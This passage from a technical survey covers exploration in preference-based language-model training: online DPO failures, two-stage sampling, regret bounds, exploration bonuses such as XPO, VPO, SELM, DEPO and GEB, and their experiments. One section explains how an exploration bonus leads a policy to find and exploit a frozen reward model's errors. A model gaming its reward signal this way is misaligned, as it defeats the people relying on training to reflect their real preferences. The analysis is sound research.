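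Kim and colleagues' result also doesn't contradict the failure of online DPO. It requires the first batch to exceed a threshold proportional to C(R), which can grow exponentially in R, and therefore in 1/β when β is about 1/R. Kim and colleagues accept that a learner sampling from π_ref can't avoid needing this first batch. Their theorem also excludes targets as concentrated as the one in the two-response case, because λ would be close to zero for such targets.

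The recursion suggests how to divide a labelling budget. With A = 1, halving the distance takes about 207 pairs at a distance of 3.1, 30 at 1, and 489 at 0.1. Early batches need more labels because coverage is poor, and late ones because the differences being measured are small. Under a further condition on how fast C(r) grows, Kim and colleagues prove that a schedule with a large first batch, shrinking middle batches and a large final batch needs only about as many labels in total as the first and last batches alone.

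### What happens with language models

Kim and colleagues tested batched online DPO with β = 0.05 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A separate reward model labelled two sampled responses to each prompt. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

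| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.97% | 31.37% |
| DPO on fixed data, three passes | 41.26% | 41.18% |
| Online DPO, after one batch | 39.83% | 37.64% |
| Online DPO, after two batches | 43.16% | 40.99% |
| Online DPO, after three batches | 45.44% | 43.54% |

The model trained on fresh samples finished 4.2 percentage points ahead of the model trained on fixed data in the length-controlled rate and 2.4 points ahead in the raw rate. Fresh samples caused no obvious loss of general ability, though the fixed-data model scored higher on three of the six other benchmarks, by 1.1 points on science questions, 1.6 on truthfulness and a negligible 0.01 on the third.

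In a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, online DPO kept improving over five batches. DPO on the first batch alone stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

These comparisons match the number of training passes but not the number of labels, because three fresh batches contain three times as many labelled pairs as one batch reused three times. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the extra labels rather than better coverage. Neither experiment measured coverage, and the reward model supplied more consistent labels than human annotators would. The results are good evidence that passive sampling improves a capable model, but weak evidence about how it finds responses that the model almost never writes.

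In the same experiments, REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in reward, measures its KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original π_ref. This changes the target over successive rounds. If every update is exact, K rounds produce π_ref·exp(K·r/β), the target policy for a KL weight of β/K. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore move the policy toward the target for β = 0.02, which can be far harder to cover.

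REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.81% in the third round and fell to 42.90% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues tested a modified version that subtracts part of the reward the policy has already learned, and its win rate rose every round, reaching 44.07%. Because β changed between rounds in the REBEL runs, they don't isolate the effect of the moving reference. The algebra alone is a good reason to keep the original π_ref in the loss.

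### Sampling in two stages

Frequent updates are inconvenient when people supply the labels. Zhao and colleagues show that two rounds of labelling can be enough if the reference policy covers the reward functions well. Their method works as follows:

1. Label m pairs sampled from π_ref, fit a reward model r̂₀, and compute its best policy π̂₀, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂₀/β).
2. Label n pairs sampled from π̂₀, refit the reward on all the data, and compute the final policy.

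The first stage only needs to estimate the reward to within β on every response, up to a constant for each prompt. The D² coefficient bounds the ratio of the squared error on any one response to the average squared error on the data. This average falls as 1/m, so m of order D²/β² is enough.

An error of at most β changes the policy only moderately. Let r̂ be the final reward estimate, and suppose that r̂ and r̂₀ are both within β of the true reward. Any reward between r̂ and the true reward then differs from r̂₀ by at most 2β. The exponential weights and the normalising constants each differ by a factor of at most e², so the best policy for that reward is at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as π̂₀ to produce any given response.

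The loss of the final policy is at most 1/β times its average squared reward error under the in-between policy. It is therefore at most 55/β times the average under π̂₀, which the second stage measures directly. An n of order 1/(β·ε) makes this small enough, and it doesn't depend on the reference policy's coverage at all. The total is of order

max{ D²/β², 1/(β·ε) },

multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards and by a factor that is exponential in the reward range. With D² = 500, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 50,000 and 1,000. Fixed data would need D²/(β·ε), or 500,000, on the same scale.

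Two-stage sampling reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about β/ε. At β = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the first stage needs 1.25 million labels on this scale, compared with 2.5 million for fixed data. Two-stage sampling therefore helps most when the penalty is strong and high precision is required. When ε is small, every method needs on the order of 1/(β·ε) labels on some problems, so more rounds can't remove the second term in general.

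The result relies on the strong assumption that D² is moderate. This assumption can hold when the rewards of rare responses follow from those of common ones, but not when every response has a separate reward and some are very rare.

In the two-response case at β = 0.02, D²/β² is about 1.3 million. About 20,000 pairs would usually be enough to show which response the policy should favour, but both numbers grow as the better response becomes rarer. When Zhao and colleagues replace D² with a density ratio over all policies near the reference, the coverage coefficient multiplies 1/(β·ε) again. They leave open whether a better analysis could avoid this.

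### Greedy sampling and logarithmic regret

Researchers who study online learning often add up the losses over all rounds. This total is called regret:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J_β(π*) − J_β(π_t)], for t from 1 to T.

If regret grows only as log T, the average loss per round falls roughly as 1/T, so the learner needs about 1/ε rounds to reach an average loss of ε. Without the KL penalty, regret usually grows as √T.

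*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves logarithmic regret for a method that does not favour uncertain responses. In each round, the method samples one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, fits a reward to all the labels so far, and moves to the best policy for that reward. It is "greedy" because it uses the estimated reward without adjusting for uncertainty, but it still samples at random from the resulting policy.

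Sampling one response from π_ref prevents the permanent mistake that online DPO can make after one misleading label. Even if the current policy almost never produces the better response, π_ref still produces it with probability p in each round, so the correct labels will eventually outnumber the wrong ones.

The guarantee depends on the penalty limiting density ratios. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for some candidate reward stays within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy. Any two such policies therefore differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β), so the current policy always covers the target within that factor. The proof uses this worst-case bound instead of assuming coverage.

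The constant is correspondingly large. The theorem bounds regret by a multiple of exp(1/β)·d·log(N·T), where N is the number of candidate rewards and d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner can still mispredict the reward of a new response after seeing many others. But the proof in the appendix gives a larger factor, (4/β)·exp(2/β + 1). For preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the exponent in the proof rises to 9/β.

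Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the exponential factor by exploring deliberately. Their algorithm adds a bonus b(x, y) to the estimated reward. The bonus is large where the candidate rewards that fit the data still differ. The algorithm's regret is of order (1/β)·d·log(N·T). The table compares the factors that depend on β.

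| β | Greedy, theorem: exp(1/β) | Greedy, proof: (4/β)·exp(2/β + 1) | Optimistic: 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 13,000 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 5.3 × 10^10 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^46 | 50 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy of this kind can't lose more than 2 per round. At β = 0.1, the bound from the greedy proof doesn't improve on that limit until the number of rounds is in the tens of billions.

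The bonus works because it keeps the estimated reward at or above the true reward, so the argument for pessimism applies in reverse. When the error Δ is never negative, the covariance of Δ² and Δ can't be negative, so the average squared error is highest at the learner's current policy instead of at the target. New labels from that policy reduce exactly the error that limits its performance, and no change of measure is needed.

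In the two-response case at β = 0.02, an optimistic learner gives an unseen response an estimate near 1 and soon estimates the worse response at about 0.5. It multiplies the odds of the unseen response by exp(0.5/0.02), or about 7 × 10^10, and samples it almost immediately. This takes few samples because only one response is unknown. In a lookup table for a language model, the eluder dimension would be on the order of the number of prompts times the number of responses, and the optimistic learner would use up its samples on nonsense. Its guarantee is useful only when labels on some responses give a lot of information about others. The theorem also uses numerical rewards, though according to the paper the method should extend to comparisons.

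Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether greedy sampling needs its exponential factor. The two-response case suggests that it does. Until the better response appears, every candidate reward fits the labels equally well. If the fitting step gives both responses the same estimated reward until then, the policy stays at π_ref, as in online DPO.

In a harder version, the better response has reward 1 and reference probability exp(−0.9/β), and the other response has reward 0. The learner then loses about 0.1 in each round, and there is a one-in-three chance that this lasts for ½·exp(0.9/β) rounds. A better proof might therefore reduce exp(2/β) to roughly exp(1/β), but it could not reduce it to a low power of 1/β unless the algorithm breaks ties in favour of untried responses.

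The simulations in the greedy paper don't test this problem. They have six possible responses and mostly use β = 1, with a few runs at 1/2 and 1/3. Greedy sampling converged at a similar rate to optimism, with slightly higher regret. This supports the idea that exploration adds little when β is large and there are few responses.

### Learning only which response is best

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that logarithmic regret understates how well greedy methods work. A learner may identify the best response long before its policy assigns the right probability to every response. Kang therefore measures only the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted reward, and calls this loss temperature-zero regret.

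By this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long online training continues, and learning from fixed data takes only about log(1/ε) comparisons. Both results hold mainly because of an assumption that, for every candidate reward and almost every prompt, the best response beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. Once the reward estimate is accurate enough to rank the best response first, the loss is zero, and the chance of a wrong ranking falls exponentially with the number of labels.

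The margin assumption is hard to believe for language models. A good answer usually has many paraphrases of nearly equal quality, including some that differ only in punctuation. Kang interprets the margin as a difference that people can reliably notice, but the theorem requires a unique best response. Finding that response is also a problem, because nobody can search every possible answer.

The effect of coverage again appears in the constants. For online learning from preference pairs, the upper bound on total regret grows as exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute value of the reward after subtracting its average under the reference policy. At B = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 2 × 10^17.

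The result for fixed data has no explicit factor of this kind, but it depends on how much the average loss rises when a wrong reward replaces the true one. In the two-response case at β = 0.02, reversing the two rewards raises the average loss by only 0.0005, because few pairs contain both responses. The theorem's bound on the expected loss then falls by a factor of e for every 1.6 billion comparisons. Far fewer comparisons are actually needed, but a logarithmic dependence on ε doesn't mean that few labels are enough.

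Kang's simulations reuse the six-response setting, with a uniform reference policy and β between 1/3 and 1. The loss from choosing the top-ranked response was close to zero well before the 100th comparison. The reference policy produced each response with probability 1/6, so the learner easily found the best one.

### When passive sampling is a sound choice

The table shows where the cost of coverage enters each result.

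| Method | Source | Guarantee or failure | Where coverage enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, one pair per round | Xie and colleagues | Can stay at π_ref for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds | The wait for the first good response |
| Online DPO in batches | Kim and colleagues | Larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε) labels | The minimum batch size |
| Two-stage sampling | Zhao and colleagues | Larger of D²/β² and 1/(β·ε) labels | The first stage, and the assumption that D² is moderate |
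| Greedy sampling | Wu and colleagues | Regret of order log T | A constant exponential in 1/β |
| Greedy sampling, top response only | Kang | Regret below a fixed limit | A constant exponential in 1/β |
| Optimistic sampling | Zhao and colleagues | Regret of order (1/β)·d·log T | Replaced by the eluder dimension d |

All the passive methods begin by sampling from π_ref, so the reference policy's measured success rate is the best guide to whether they will work. Suppose a share p of reference responses have a reward 0.5 higher than the rest, and β = 0.02. For a 95% chance that one update gives the better responses more than half of the weight, the first batch needs about 580 pairs if p is 5%, 41,000 if p is 0.1%, and 110 million if p is one in a million. Passive sampling is a sensible default in the first case and affordable with AI annotators in the second. In the third, it is hopeless unless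 the learner can recognise the better responses by features they share with common ones.

These pairs can come from different prompts. If good responses to many prompts share a feature, such as checking a calculation before giving the answer, a neural reward model or policy can learn it from all of those prompts together. Improvement on easier prompts can then raise the success rate on harder ones. But a high average success rate isn't enough if the most important prompts need a skill that rarely appears in the model's responses to any prompt.

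Passive sampling is safer when the learner updates after large batches rather than single pairs, keeps the original π_ref in the loss, and retains earlier labels. Taking some responses from π_ref in every round also lets the learner recover from an early mistake. A larger β makes passive sampling more reliable, but partly because the target then gives less weight to rare responses, which is a drawback when those responses are valuable.

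In the two-response case, a flat reward curve and evenly split labels can mean either that the policy has reached the target or that it is stuck at π_ref, because both policies produce pairs of equal quality. Annotators can distinguish the two cases by comparing the policy's responses with some from another source, such as experts or a stronger model. If the policy clearly loses and its samples almost never include responses as good as the outside ones, further passive rounds are unlikely to help, and the learner needs a way to make such responses appear more often.

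## Adding an exploration bonus to the training loss

A policy that stays at π_ref keeps producing pairs that carry no new information, so the training loss has to favour responses that the labels don't yet cover. An exploration bonus is an extra term that does this. It is usually justified by optimism, which means acting on the highest estimate of reward that is consistent with the data. The learner then either gets a high reward or collects new labels showing that the estimate was too high.

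Like pessimistic methods, the optimistic algorithm of Zhao and colleagues needs an error estimate for every response. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), introduced by Xie and colleagues in 2024, avoids these estimates and instead applies optimism to one number per prompt, the highest penalised value that any policy can reach.

### The XPO algorithm

XPO starts from π_ref and repeats three steps:

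1. Draw a prompt x, then sample one response y from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the original π_ref.
2. Ask the annotator which is better, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
3. From the class Π of available policies, choose the one that minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ|x) + Σ (DPO loss on each pair),

where both sums run over all rounds so far.

After the last round, the learner keeps the policy from the round with the highest J_β on validation data. With α = 0, the algorithm is online DPO with a different source for ỹ. With α > 0, the loss also falls when the policy gives less probability to the responses that π_ref produced.

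It isn't obvious why this counts as optimism. The link is the relation behind DPO,

β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − V*(x),

where V*(x) = β·log Z(x) is the best achievable value for the prompt. Any other policy π in the class is also the best policy for some reward r_π, with its own best value V_π, and the same relation holds between them. Averaging it over responses from π_ref and rearranging gives

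V_π(x) = E_ref[r_π(x, ỹ)] − β·E_ref[log(π(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x))]

= E_ref[r_π(x, ỹ)] + β·KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Comparisons can't determine the absolute level of reward, so we can set the average reward of reference responses to its true value for every candidate. The implied best value V_π then rises as π gives those responses less probability. A policy that moves away from common responses implies a high estimate of what is achievable, because the move is worthwhile only if something else is much better.

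In the two-response case at β = 0.02, let Π contain only the reference policy and the target, as Xie and colleagues do. The reference policy implies a best value of 0.501, and the target implies 0.875. The first labelled pair is almost always two copies of the worse response, so both policies have the same DPO loss. The target's log-probability for the worse response is 18.75 lower, so any positive α breaks the tie in the target's favour. The learner then compares the better response with the worse one in the second round.

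The annotator picks the wrong response 38% of the time. One wrong label raises the target's DPO loss to 0.28 above the reference policy's, and with α = 0.001 the learner returns to π_ref. Each new reference response then counts another 0.019 in the target's favour, so the learner tries the better response again after about 15 rounds in total.

### Why poor coverage by π_ref doesn't ruin the guarantee

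The proof starts from an exact formula for the shortfall of any policy. Let e_π(y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y), which is the error in the policy's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Then

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β·E_ref[log π(ỹ|x) − log π*(ỹ|x)] + E_π[e_π(y)] − E_ref[e_π(ỹ)].

The term with the two log-probabilities equals V* − V_π. It is positive only if the policy implies too low a best value, which the bonus discourages. The two remaining terms measure how badly the policy predicts the reward difference between one of its own responses and a reference response. XPO draws ỹ from π_ref so that it labels pairs of this kind. Xie and colleagues warn that if both responses come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore at small β even when π_ref has good coverage.

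The labels so far are for responses from earlier policies, while the error is on responses from the current one. The effect of this mismatch is limited by coverability, C_cov, which is the coverage coefficient of the best possible data distribution μ. A response y counts as new until the probabilities that earlier policies gave it add up to C_cov·μ(y). No single policy gives y a probability above C_cov·μ(y), so the probability that the policies place on new responses, summed over all rounds, is at most 2·C_cov, however long training lasts. Once a response is no longer new, earlier labels constrain the error on it, and the remaining effect of the mismatch grows only as C_cov·log T.

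With a suitable α, XPO comes within ε of the target after a number of comparisons of order

(V_max + R_max)² · exp(4·R_max) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε²,

leaving out logarithms of T and of the failure probability. R_max is the largest possible reward, and V_max/β is the largest log-ratio to π_ref of any policy in the class. The exponential factor, which comes from the flatness of the Bradley-Terry curve at large reward differences, is 55 at R_max = 1 and about 5 × 10^8 at R_max = 5.

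This bound does not grow exponentially in 1/β. In the two-response case, C_cov is at most 2 for every β, because when each response is sampled half the time, no policy can give a response more than twice its sampling probability.

The same argument bounds C_cov by A when there are A responses. A is very large for a language model, so C_cov is small only when the policies in the class overlap heavily or share structure. If rewards are linear in d features, the general version of the theorem replaces C_cov with a coefficient of order d, and the requirement becomes roughly d²/ε².

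#### Assumptions and optimisation

The theorem assumes that Π contains the target policy, that V_max is finite, and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The prompt may be random, but the next state after each token must be deterministic, which excludes tool calls with unpredictable results. With such calls, the relation between log-ratio and reward no longer holds for each individual sequence.

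The learner must also minimise the loss exactly in every round, and this is hard because the loss isn't convex. Consider policies proportional to π_ref·exp(θ·φ/β). The DPO loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so the normalising constant cancels and what remains is convex in θ. The bonus involves one response at a time, so the constant stays:

log π(ỹ|x) = log π_ref(ỹ|x) + θ·φ(ỹ)/β − log(normalising constant).

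The exploration bonus is a concave function of θ. Adding it to a convex loss can create several local minima, and a gradient method may stop at a poor one. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation problem to get harder as β shrinks, and note that the loss becomes convex when β is well above R_max.

Consider the two-response case with β = 0.02, and let g be the policy's implicit reward for the better response minus its implicit reward for the worse one. Raising g lowers the worse response's log-probability at a rate of 0.1 at π_ref, but at a rate of 50 once the policy mostly produces the better response. The bonus is therefore about 500 times weaker at π_ref, where exploration is most needed. If the policy is a lookup table, a gradient step that lowers the probability of one response raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so common alternatives gain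 first. In a neural network, the outcome also depends on which responses share features.

### Related bonuses

Two other papers from May 2024 reached nearly the same loss. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the reward model. It fits a reward to the labels, with a bonus of α times the best value achievable under that reward. To fix the reward's level, VPO requires the average reward to be zero under a chosen "calibration" policy. Substituting the relation between reward and policy turns the best value into −β·E_cal[log(π/π_ref)], so the practical loss adds αβ·E_cal[log π]. With π_ref as the calibration policy, this is XPO's bonus with a weight of αβ instead of α.

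VPO's guarantee is weaker. For rewards linear in d features, its regret over T rounds is of order

exp(2B + B/β)·√(κ·d·T),

where B bounds the length of the reward's parameter vector and κ is the largest ratio between the calibration and reference policies. At B = 1, the exponential factor is 160,000 for β = 0.1 and about 4 × 10^22 for β = 0.02.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SELM, which maximises the fit to the labels plus α times the largest penalised advantage over a reference response. This again leads to a bonus of αβ·E_ref[log π]. The practical version replaces π_ref with the latest policy after every iteration. As with REBEL, the target after three exact rounds would then be the one for β/3 instead of β, so a comparison with a method that keeps π_ref fixed does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

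SELM's theorem covers a different algorithm, closer to XPO, and guarantees a policy within ε of optimal after a number of comparisons of order 1/ε². That order hides a factor of exp(2R), where R bounds the log-ratio between any policy in the class and π_ref. In the two-response case at β = 0.02, R must be at least 18.75, so this factor is at least about 2 × 10^16. XPO's bound depends on the same log-ratio only through V_max², so it does not grow exponentially with R.

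The newest variant, DEPO, brings back an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each response by the average of the model's last hidden layer over its tokens, projected to 512 numbers. For a pair of responses, let ψ be the difference between their representations and let V be the sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty about the pair's reward difference is

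b(x, y, y′) = w·√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where w sets the width of the confidence interval. This is large when past comparisons rarely differed in the direction of ψ. The bonus is the average of σ(implicit reward difference + b), with y from the policy and y′ from a separate sampling policy. It rewards responses that might beat the sampled one, with extra credit for unfamiliar directions.

| Method | Term added to the loss | What lowers the loss | Guarantee |
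|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | α·log π(ỹ), with ỹ from π_ref | Less probability on reference responses | Comparisons of order C_cov/ε² |
| VPO | αβ·log π(y), with y from the calibration policy | Less probability on that policy's responses | Regret of order √T, with a factor exponential in 1/β |
| SELM | αβ·log π(ỹ), with ỹ from the latest reference model | Less probability on that model's responses | Comparisons of order 1/ε², for a different algorithm |
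| DEPO | −α·σ(implicit reward difference + b) | Possible wins in unfamiliar feature directions | Regret in win probability of order d·√T |

DEPO's theorem assumes linear rewards and measures regret by how often the annotator prefers the response, without a KL penalty. The paper also gives a bound for diverse data, but apart from constants and logarithms, it is never better than the general bound. It assumes that the feature differences ψ have an average square of at least γ in every direction, and it replaces the general bound's d·√T with √(d·T/γ). The theorem also assumes that ψ has length at most 1, so the average squares over d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1 and γ can't exceed 1/d. At γ = 1/d the new term equals d·√T, and at smaller γ it is larger.

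The training objective also differs from the bonus in the theorem. It uses stored pairs to avoid drawing fresh samples, and adds σ(β·log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] + b) for the sampling policy's response y′. As printed, this formula raises the probability of y′, while the theorem's bonus lowers it. A larger b also weakens the effect, because the slope of σ falls from 0.25 at 0 to 0.05 at 3. If the code follows the formula, DEPO's results don't test the idea of rewarding uncertain directions.

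### A later criticism of the theory

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the common theory behind these bonuses fails. Suppose the learner rewards a high best value, β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)], without fixing the level of reward. Replacing r by the implicit reward β·log(π/π_ref) turns this into

β·log E_ref[π/π_ref] = β·log 1 = 0.

The bonus drops out, leaving the plain DPO loss. Adding a constant to every reward also shows the problem, because it raises the best value by that constant without changing the policy or the fit to the labels. Under some other divergences, including forward KL, the corresponding bonus pulls the policy back towards π_ref.

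The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to the losses people use. SELM subtracts the reward of a reference response, VPO sets an average to zero, and XPO penalises the log-probabilities of reference responses directly. In each case, the term that remains after the cancellation drives exploration. Li and colleagues accept that the implemented losses work under KL.

They also object that VPO's code replaces the calibration policy with rejected responses, whose average reward isn't zero. Any fixed distribution would work, because the reward's overall level is arbitrary, but the distribution of rejected responses changes with the policy, which VPO's theorem doesn't allow for.

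Their alternative, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), is a family of terms that give a larger upward push to responses that π_ref rarely produces. One member penalises π(y) on responses from π_ref. The XPO, VPO and SELM bonuses, as implemented, are special cases. GEB's definition of optimism uses low probability under π_ref as a proxy for uncertainty, so it favours exploring nonsense as much as rare good answers.

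### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three iterations, each with a large batch of pairs. The final model scored 29.35 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.33 for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues caution that results on both benchmarks can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

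These runs also differed from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, and α was 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third. With β = 0.1, the DPO gradient for a pair initially gives each response's log-probability a weight of β/2 = 0.05, about 5,000 times the weight of the bonus. It would be surprising if such a small term had a large effect.

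The table gives final results from all five papers. The two rows from Li and colleagues are win rates against the model before preference training, and the other rows are benchmark scores. The last column gives results for DEPO or the best of three GEB variants.

| Experiment | Base model and measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SELM | VPO | Newer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.33 | 29.35 | – | – | – |
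| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 | – | – | – |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.19 | – | 24.25 | – | – |
| Mei and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.19 | – | – | 22.15 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral 7B, win rate | 78.42 | 79.71 | 77.56 | 78.57 | 81.00 (GEB) |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, win rate | 73.11 | 72.40 | 74.19 | 71.61 | 74.98 (GEB) |
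| Zhang, Tang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.14 | 38.23 | – | – | 41.56 (DEPO) |

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, each of the three 2024 bonuses performed worse than iterative DPO on one of the two base models. The GEB variants performed better than iterative DPO on both, but they barely changed the variety of the text. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB.

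The 2026 results are more favourable. On AlpacaEval 2, DEPO scored 5.4 points higher than iterative DPO, with reported margins of about 0.6 on each score, and XPO scored 2.1 points higher. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, DEPO's win rate was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for DPO, 72.9% for XPO and 73.2% for POPO, a 2025 method whose bonus resembles DEPO's without the uncertainty term. Iterative DPO scored 8.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than in the XPO paper, with the same base model and number of iterations but a different labelling model. This difference is larger than the gain from any of the bonuses, so other changes to the training procedure can matter more than the bonus.

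Chat benchmarks are a weak test of exploration, because a capable model already produces good chat responses fairly often. Li and colleagues ran a better test using 17,000 mathematics problems. They removed about 5,000 that the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the rest using labels from a verifier. Average pass@16 on three test sets was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the GEB variants.

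In a programming experiment that labelled pairs by running tests, DEPO solved 18.8% of medium problems, compared with 14.5% for DPO and 15.2% for XPO. On hard problems, DEPO solved 9.7%, DPO 8.7% and XPO 9.4%. DEPO's advantage was smaller on hard problems, where it should have been largest if it came mainly from finding rare solutions.

### Setting the bonus weight

If α is too small, the bonus has no visible effect. SELM with a weight of 0.0001 behaved almost exactly like iterative DPO.

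A weight that is too large keeps the estimates inflated even when labels are plentiful. Suppose that in the two-response case at β = 0.02, the learner has many pairs that contain both responses, with one reference response per pair. The loss is then smallest where

σ(g) = 0.62 + α/β,

and 0.62 is the true win rate of the better response. At α = 0.001, the implicit reward advantage g settles at 0.72, although the true advantage is 0.5. Above α = 0.0076 the right side exceeds 1, and nothing but the limits of the policy class stops g from growing. Now suppose the rare response is really the worse one, so that it wins only 38% of its comparisons. At α = 0.01, the minimum still has the policy producing it almost every time.

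This is why α in the theorem is proportional to β/√(C_cov·T). With four times as many comparisons, α should be half as large. The formula doesn't give a value for α, since C_cov is unknown and the constant is unspecified, but it supports lowering α over time. Xie and colleagues lower it to zero, so the last update also doesn't reward further departure from the reference responses.

Values of α can't be compared directly across papers, because VPO's formula multiplies α by β and GEB's variants differ in scale. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the ratio of the bonus term to the main loss. Their results were stable when this ratio was between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². Larger ratios made performance worse, and smaller ones gave the same results as no bonus.

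In a summarisation task, Mei and colleagues found that VPO's win rate fluctuated more during training at a weight of 0.1 than at 0.01, though the larger weight did better in the end. On AlpacaEval prompts, DEPO's win rate was 92.8% at its default weight and 89.6% at twice the default, compared with 91.2% for iterative DPO. A tenth of the default weight gave 90.2%, also below iterative DPO, so differences of about one point in this experiment may be noise.

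Another weakness of XPO's bonus is that log π(ỹ) has no lower limit. A flexible model can keep reducing the loss by making the sampled responses less likely, even if no better responses replace them. Xie and colleagues stopped counting the bonus once a log-ratio went beyond 500 in either direction. Li and colleagues apply their bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't make the preferred ones less likely.

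The best way to choose the bonus weight is to run one iteration with the bonus and one without, from the same starting point and on the same prompts. If the new samples have about the same log-probabilities under π_ref in both runs, the weight is too small to produce exploration. If the bonus run produces more rare responses but they are incoherent, or if the preferred responses in the dataset become much less likely, the weight is too large.

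### When the labeller is wrong about rare responses

A bonus steers the policy towards responses that π_ref seldom produces, where a reward model is often least reliable. If one frozen reward model supplies all the labels, the bonus leads the policy to find that model's errors sooner and learn to exploit them.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues give the standard reply that exploration produces the labels needed to correct an overestimate. If the learner's implicit reward for a response is too high, the policy produces that response, annotators reject it, and the DPO loss then outweighs the bonus. This corrects errors in the learner's own estimate but not errors made by the labeller, because each new label repeats the labeller's mistake and reinforces it in the learner.

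For example, suppose the rare response in the two-response case has a hidden flaw that makes its true reward 0, but the labeller treats its reward as 1. At β = 0.02, online DPO would probably stay at π_ref for hundreds of rounds, with a true value of 0.499. XPO finds the flawed response in the second round and soon settles on it. The policy's true value is then −0.125, because it receives no reward and still incurs the KL penalty.

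In VPO, the sign of the bonus depends on whether fresh labels are being collected. When the dataset is fixed, Mei and colleagues reverse the sign, which makes the method pessimistic and draws the policy towards the calibration policy's responses. On multiple-choice science questions, DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after about 1,000 training steps, while the pessimistic version kept its accuracy.

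The experiments only partly show how serious the problem is. SELM's labels came from a fixed ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, and DEPO's from a fixed reward model with 8 billion. DEPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 was measured by a different judge than the one that labelled its training data, so the policy wasn't merely exploiting its labeller. But a judge can share the labeller's biases, and an average score can hide failures on the rare responses that the bonus is supposed to find. Unit tests and answer checkers are safer labellers for unusual responses, if they test what the user wants.

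A practitioner can check the labeller against experts before relying on a bonus. The experts label 200 pairs in which a response from the bonus-trained policy has an unusually low probability under π_ref, and 200 ordinary pairs. The practitioner then compares how often the usual labeller agrees with them on each set. A fall in agreement from 75% on ordinary pairs to 60% on the unusual ones would be about three standard errors, and the labeller would then need training on such responses before the learner explores further.

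## Choosing which responses to compare

An exploration bonus changes which responses the policy produces. A learner can also leave the loss unchanged, generate more responses than annotators will label, and choose which two to send them. In the two-response case at β = 0.02, a learner that labels every pair it draws needs about 20,000 labels to collect the 76 mixed pairs required for a reliable update. If it instead draws 16 responses at a time and requests a label only when both kinds appear, which happens 3% of the time, it needs only 76 labels. It still has to draw about 40,000 responses, because selection doesn't make the policy more likely to generate the better response.

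With more kinds of response, the hard part is deciding which pairs to label. *CoAct* (2026) defines the usual procedure, active preference learning. In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. An acquisition rule ranks the possible pairs, annotators label the top few, and training updates the model. A good rule prioritises pairs whose outcome the learner can't yet predict, and whose rewards matter for responses the target policy may favour.

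### Why lopsided comparisons are poor value

At a reward gap of g, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is σ(g)·(1 − σ(g)), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and about 0.0066 at a gap of 5. Dividing a small error in the estimated win probability by this slope gives the error in the estimated gap. An error of 0.001 in the probability therefore means an error of 0.004 in the gap when two responses are equally good, but when the gap is 5 it means an error of 0.15, which is almost 40 times as large.

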